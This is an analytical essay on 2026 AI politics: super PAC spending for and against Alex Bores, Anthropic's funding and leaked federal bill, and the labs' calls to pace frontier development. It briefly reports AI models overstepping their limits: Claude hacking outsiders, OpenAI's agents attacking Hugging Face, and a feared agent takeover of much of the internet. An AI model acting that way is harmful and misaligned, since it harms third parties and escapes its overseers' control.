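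Leading the Future also accused Bores of working for Anthropic, a competitor of its donors. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Rival candidates repeated the accusation. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between two ideologies, one of which favored regulating the powerful.

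### Who paid for the fight?

Published totals for the race differ mainly because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* compares only the two main networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes other groups that favour AI regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a third set of figures.

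| Source | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Groups counted on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | about $8 million | about $13 million | Public First |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | Public First |
| Stan | over $8.1 million | about $15 million | Public First |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | Public First and its allies |

The NOTUS figures add up to about $21 million, which agrees with Sledge's total for the two networks. Most of the gap between $13 million and $19 million probably comes from two allied groups that *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists. You Can Push Back belongs to Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC. Stan's $15 million is harder to explain. It may come from later filings, or include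 some of the allies' spending under Public First's name.

By every count, Bores's supporters spent at least $5 million more than Leading the Future did. In November 2025 he had good reason to call himself the target of a powerful industry, but by June 2026 he also had more AI-related money supporting him than any other candidate.

Some of that money came from people who cared about AI safety for its own sake. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised him for spending political capital on AI safety before it was popular, and said the industry wanted to "crush him" as a signal to others. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, objected to the description of his network as an Anthropic tool, saying it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which fought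 preemption.

### A defeat that changed little

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, by about 39% to 35%. Schlossberg came a distant third.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future had spent $8 million, and the nominee supported the same law as the man it had attacked. Before the vote, Carson had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

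It is also doubtful that the network caused Bores's defeat, because Lasher was the favourite. He had worked for Nadler, and Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg all endorsed him. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, but Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who wanted national rules "with strong and smart guardrails".

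Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocate whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

Calvin is probably right that the attack made Bores famous. But serious candidates usually rise in the polls as voters learn their names, and the $13 million to $19 million spent in support of Bores must have helped. Nobody can say how much of his rise came from a backlash against the attack. It is safer to conclude that $8 million of hostile advertising did not stop him from becoming one of the two leading candidates.

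Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 1047, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signalled that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First weakened that threat by signalling that it would spend money to defend those politicians.

The threat does not seem to have deterred legislators much. Illinois passed SB 315 during the campaign against Bores, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress a month after he lost. But some politicians may have dropped their plans, which would leave no public trace. Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI.

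### Other authors of safety bills

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was an even more obvious target than Bores. In 2026 he ran for the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, and in November he beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Chan conceded the day after the vote (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

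Wiener won his race for Congress. Public First supported him, according to Gage, but Leading the Future did not mount another campaign like the one in Manhattan. Kovacevich said in June that the New York primary was the only race so far in which the two sides had fought each other, and Gage does not list Wiener's race among those Leading the Future entered in the general election. The network may have learned from its experience with Bores, or it may have seen little to gain from helping Chan, since it had no obvious reason to expect her to be more sympathetic than Wiener.

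The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill he had sponsored. He made an issue of money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" in his campaign for the state Senate, and he won in the same week that Bores lost, Axios reported. His win suggests that a Republican could defy the administration on AI and still win election. The case is poor evidence about the labs, because the White House had its own reasons for opposing state laws.

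Leading the Future concentrated its attack on one man, in line with Fairshake's method, and the attack didn't work well enough to be worth repeating. These cases therefore don't amount to a purge of people who write safety bills.

### The November results

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by White and cited by Stan. Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry's political power. By that count, the industry's opponents outspent its defenders, though the opponents included Anthropic's allies.

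Leading the Future became cautious about spending after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the network had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. The network had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group said broke federal disclosure rules. The published totals may therefore not show everything the network's money paid for.

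Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The close race it spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Candidates the network backed also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

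It did better in Florida's 25th district, where its candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First supported. Gage does not count that race as competitive, but the two networks again backed opposing candidates.

A candidate's party was a better guide to the result than which AI network had paid for the advertisements. Four Democrats backed by Public First won, including Wiener, while four of its Republicans lost, and Gage names only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as an exception. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, won control of Congress. Party seems a simpler explanation for these results than Public First's claim that the night was "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

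AI may still have contributed to the Democrats' success. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Earlier in the year, AI had ranked only 29th of 39 issues in polling cited by Rogelberg, but the two polls asked different questions, so they don't show how much opinion changed. Voters can also oppose a data centre without supporting rules on catastrophic risk. Many who disliked the industry were probably thinking about jobs, electricity or the buildings themselves.

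In early October, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. Altman was commenting on results, though, and did not say that the attack on Bores had been wrong. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million and said that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort".

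### Allies on one side, enemies on the other

The campaign against Bores is strong evidence against an industry-wide alliance. OpenAI's president helped pay for it just after Bores got strict AI rules through a legislature. That would be very unlikely if the labs and the safety advocates had been working together for such rules.

This evidence is also less tied to earlier disputes than most other evidence of conflict. OpenAI's subpoenas grew out of a lawsuit over its restructuring, and its opposition to SB 1047 may have been about liability. The amended RAISE Act added no liability for disasters, yet Leading the Future still targeted the bill's author.

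The episode is stronger evidence against OpenAI if Brockman was acting for the company. OpenAI says his gifts were personal, in which case they show the views of one very senior executive. They would show rather more if Lehane shaped the network as well as advising on it. OpenAI can't be held responsible for every choice Leading the Future made, and the more convincing its denials are, the less this race shows about its attitude to the advocates. Judging by the main donor lists, Google was not involved, so the race adds nothing to the evidence from its lobbying against SB 1047.

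The same race fits a partial alliance very well. Public First, which Anthropic backed, supported a candidate whom a rival lab's president was helping to attack. Anthropic had restricted the use of its own donations, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million, and some of the company's staff and investors funded allied groups.

Kovacevich even thought Leading the Future existed because of Anthropic. Without the company's efforts to advance state AI laws, he told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He speaks for a trade group that opposed those laws, and the investors behind Leading the Future were fighting AI regulation before Anthropic endorsed any of it. But if he is even partly right, the super PACs were fighting over a real partnership between one lab and the advocates.

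Anthropic's head of policy criticised the RAISE Act in 2025, when Bores was trying to get it signed. But by the time of the primary, Anthropic's political allies were his largest source of outside support. They got involved because Leading the Future attacked him. Public First was founded to counter that network, and Larsen said his decision to spend money on Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats".

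## What evidence points towards an alliance?

The best evidence for an alliance concerns Anthropic. It funds campaigners, employs people from the safety movement and has backed several laws the movement wanted. In 2026 the heads of rival labs joined it in calling for slower AI development, which revived suspicion of an industry-wide pact.

### Anthropic's political money

In the cooperative strategy that Smith and Yandle describe, bootleggers support Baptist groups. Anthropic has done this openly. Sledge reports that it has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, the network that spent heavily to help Alex Bores. Reuters reported one donation of $20 million in July 2026. Dario Amodei also personally gave Public First $1 million.

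Anthropic stipulated that nobody could spend the company's money on elections. This limits the company's direct role, but if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's policy work, that frees other donors' money for campaigns. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened. Amodei's personal gift is small compared with the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future.

Brad Carson runs both Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so a leading campaigner against preemption also heads a network that Anthropic helps to fund. Of all the facts in this dispute, this one most resembles Yandle's bootleggers paying for the Baptists' politics. Carson had already raised money from other donors, which suggests that the network would have existed without Anthropic, but the company's funding could still make the network less free to attack it.

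### Staff, investors and family

Safety advocates and Anthropic had personal ties before they had political ones. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for years the largest funder of AI safety work. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, and he joined the company in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy has also given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047.

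Researchers move between the two worlds as well. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, now works at Anthropic.

A critic can fairly say that people with these ties could easily plan together. Some advocates also have friends, spouses or former colleagues who would become richer if Anthropic did well. But the ties also have an innocent explanation. A small group of people began worrying about AI early on, and some of them founded a company while others founded charities. They stayed in touch, and some married each other.

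To show an alliance and not just the opportunity for one, a critic would need a case where the tie changed what somebody did. The Future of Life Institute is a poor example. Despite Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, in 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which would have stopped Anthropic's main business. Three years later, Amodei still held that a pause "made little sense back then".

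### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

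According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei published a statement describing the company's work with the government and its support for a national standard. He also claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

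This was a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic was hostile to the administration, but it did little to rebut the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted to capture a regulator would also want good relations with the government.

Anthropic could have given Sacks a stronger reply. His claim that it was "principally responsible" for the state bills overstates its role, because safety advocates and legislators wrote them, and Clark himself had criticised the RAISE Act a few months earlier. Whether the bills harm start-ups is more debatable. Lawfare notes that a $500 million annual revenue threshold in such laws is meant to spare smaller labs, but that start-ups say they would still face higher compliance costs.

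Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker told listeners that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". The quote is second-hand, and it fits the capture theory less well than Sacks seemed to think, because a company that confident of beating its rivals would have less need of regulators to hold them back.

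### Conviction, advantage or both?

Anthropic's leaders may support regulation because they think AI is dangerous, because the rules would help their business, or for both reasons. If they are motivated by the danger, the company should sometimes accept losses that no competitor shares, whereas if they want a business advantage, it should favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

Amodei's own theory of Anthropic combines safety with commercial advantage. He calls it a "Race to the Top" in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, good job candidates choose it over its competitors, and the competitors copy the practice to win them back. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them. On this account, safety benefits a company commercially, and the company in the lead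 benefits most. Philip Morris hoped for a similar gain in reputation from backing tobacco regulation.

In October 2026 Amodei argued about the company's record with Nathan Calvin of Encode. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange. Calvin listed nine reasons for doubting the company, including:

- $500 billion of deals for computing power
- heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research
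- a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control
- a letter to Congress blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders.

Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy needed to be flexible. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He then gave his own list of decisions that had cost the company money. They included strong safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a delay in releasing Mythos, a model able to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for decades.

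Some items on Amodei's list are weak evidence of conviction because they also benefit Anthropic. He said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, but the law also granted requests from the company that the legislature had refused in 2024. He also cited export controls on chips, which hold back Chinese competitors.

His dispute with the Pentagon is much harder to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were meanwhile negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic bore the loss alone, and its rivals stood to gain from it. The episode shows that the company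 sometimes puts principle before revenue, but it is little evidence of why Anthropic wants laws that bind others.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models is better evidence for critics, since Andreessen had predicted that the bootleggers would go after open-source AI. Willison (2026) observed that Anthropic did not sign a letter defending such models that much of the industry signed in the summer of 2026. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A crackdown would hurt companies that build cheap competitors from Anthropic's work. But nearly any company would object to that kind of copying, whatever it thought about safety.

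### The leaked bill

Anthropic's private lobbying reveals more than its essays do. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have needed a court order. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

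Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The court would have owed no deference to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. It would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that nothing required the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. But Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on labs' security and the risks of automated AI research.

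The evaluators could also have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock warned that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Self-certification was a retreat from the framework Anthropic had publicly proposed four months earlier, in June. According to The Decoder, that framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of rating and assigning them so that labs could not choose the most lenient.

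Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended most of the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put the June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request and took its thresholds from California law. He thought the power to halt a model should be guarded against abuse. He also promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating labs' ability to shut models down.

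The bill Anthropic wrote was poorly suited to shutting out competitors, because cheap audits and a high bar for blocking models would have helped OpenAI, xAI and any newcomer. Hashim's explanation is more convincing: the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company was trying to protect itself from a repeat. Weakening a safety law in this way could still be regulatory capture, but it is close to the opposite of Andreessen's cartel.

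The draft also weakens the theory that Anthropic and the advocates plan legislation together. Calvin, whose group had sponsored SB 53 with Anthropic's support, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". The critics Hashim linked to included Alex Bores, whom Anthropic's political allies had spent millions of dollars trying to elect that summer. Their reaction suggests that the company's money had not stopped either man from speaking out.

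### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

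The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,386 by September. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a company statement in which OpenAI supported the aim and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the government, "alongside other labs and the open-source community".

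The employees were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. They said competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race.

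Members of a cartel face the same problem. Each firm wants the others to limit production but is tempted to cheat, so the cartel needs someone to detect and punish cheating. A treaty on safety and an agreement to limit competition would therefore need many of the same mechanisms, including inspections and penalties. An outsider can't tell from the request alone which one the signatories wanted.

Most of the signatories were employees, not owners or chief executives, and many worked on safety, so they may be sincere Baptists working for possible bootleggers. Their employers can profit from that sincerity, but advocates outside the labs can still be entirely independent of both the signatories and their employers.

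### The September call and the lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the labs must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

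He proposed that each lab first admit independent evaluators with access similar to employees', which Anthropic promised to do at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the call for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs, "which rarely agree on anything", endorsed it within nine hours. To anyone who suspected a pact, this was the most striking event since Altman asked the Senate for licences. Amodei had also written that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic could read as describing a cartel.

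Suspicion came from both left and right. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the labs of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump foolish to deny the need for regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

On 18 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI were sued by subscribers to their chatbots. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. By early December, no court had found that such an agreement existed.

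American antitrust law distinguishes planning together from acting alike, and the same distinction separates a coordinated alliance from parallel support. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct. Four endorsements in nine hours suggest coordination, but rivals who read the same essay on the same Saturday could have responded separately. Competitors may also lobby the government together for a law that would help them, under a doctrine that dates from a 1961 Supreme Court case about railroads. Asking Congress to slow all the labs down therefore carried less legal risk for them than privately agreeing to slow down.

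Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. It would be surprising for the labs to disagree in public about whether they could lawfully discuss a plan they had already agreed on.

Even a proven agreement among the labs would not show that they were allied with the advocates, since companies can form a cartel without advocates' help.

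### The November plan

Amodei set out his ideas for legislation on 30 November, in the second of his essays on pacing. He wanted any federal law to contain at least five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test frontier models.
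- Evaluators inside each lab would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A lab would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The government would pace the frontier by blocking the training or use of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

Amodei opposed a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but six weeks after the leak he had accepted much of what critics of his company's autumn draft wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. His position changed after a public fight, though it is unclear whether the critics persuaded him or only embarrassed him.

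Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits that day, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summed up the message as "Stop us, please!" Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

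By then, the charge that Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators amounted to capture would also have applied to the administration's own policy. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published that autumn, had advocated similar steps across the industry.

### Who would bear the cost?

Sacks's reply would be right if the plan mainly burdened Anthropic's competitors. The provisions differ a good deal in this respect.

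| Provision | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Small, since it already publishes risk reports | Larger for labs that disclose little, such as xAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Small, since it has already admitted some | Larger for labs that give outsiders less access |
| Government or licensed testing | Substantial, since it could no longer rely on its own judgement | Similar |
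| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Severe, since it relies heavily on its own models for research | Severe for OpenAI, lighter for labs that automate less |
| Power to block models | Severe, as it learned with Fable 5 | Depends on how capable their models are |
| State laws and lawsuits remain | Full exposure | Similar |

Anthropic already does most of what the first two provisions require, so they would give it an advantage. If it had asked only for those, the commercial explanation would be hard to reject. But the remaining provisions would limit Anthropic at least as much as most of its competitors, and the waiting period would affect it in the area where it is strongest. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

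Still, a rule can burden the leading lab and also protect its lead. If every lab has to wait equally long, the company in front stays in front, just as limits on cigarette advertising would have protected Philip Morris's market share. A newcomer might also find embedded evaluators and repeated tests harder to afford than Anthropic would. The effect on competition depends largely on how Congress would define a "significantly" more capable model. If it meant more capable than anything else on the market, only the leaders would have to wait and others could catch up. The ranking would stay the same if each company's new model were instead compared with its own last one.

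On its own, Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These measures applied only to Anthropic, so they could not have raised a rival's costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders expected the steps to cost the company little.

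### Why the advocates still don't trust the labs

If the labs had become the advocates' allies by the autumn of 2026, many advocates behaved as though nobody had told them.

Some AI safety advocates had been protesting outside the labs for years. Despite Anthropic's reputation for caution, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike at its San Francisco office in September 2025 to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Others held a similar protest at Google DeepMind in London.

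Some of the labs' own staff were also losing faith in them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Both men quit just as their chief executives were publicly endorsing a slower pace. OpenAI also dismissed three other safety researchers at about the same time, which probably damaged trust further.

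On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". This advice directly opposed Amodei's Race to the Top strategy, which depends on idealistic researchers choosing the most responsible lab. An ally would be unlikely to try to deprive its partner of the researchers it most wants to recruit.

The plan of 30 November got a better but hardly enthusiastic reception. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writing for the conservative National Review, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but called Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". The day before the plan appeared, CA23 (2026), in the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argued that the company's real strategy was to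 race to the most capable AI it thought it could control and only then pause. CA23 also accepted that Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The most detailed response came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had praised Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 in 2024. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group supported the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It also agreed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, despite "many huge problems" with giving the government that power.

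Lifland and colleagues then estimated how much time each measure would buy. Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The gain is so much shorter than the delay partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These figures all come from one group's model and are very uncertain.

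By these estimates, the requirements Anthropic was asking Congress to impose on everyone would do far more than the measures it had taken alone. This is what one would expect from a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma, but also from one that wanted credit for caution without falling behind.

The group objected mainly to the goal. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, and it thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Amodei rejects a pause and wants development to continue at a safer speed. Like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, advocates and labs could back the same rule, in this case a waiting period, but the advocates would keep asking for the pause.
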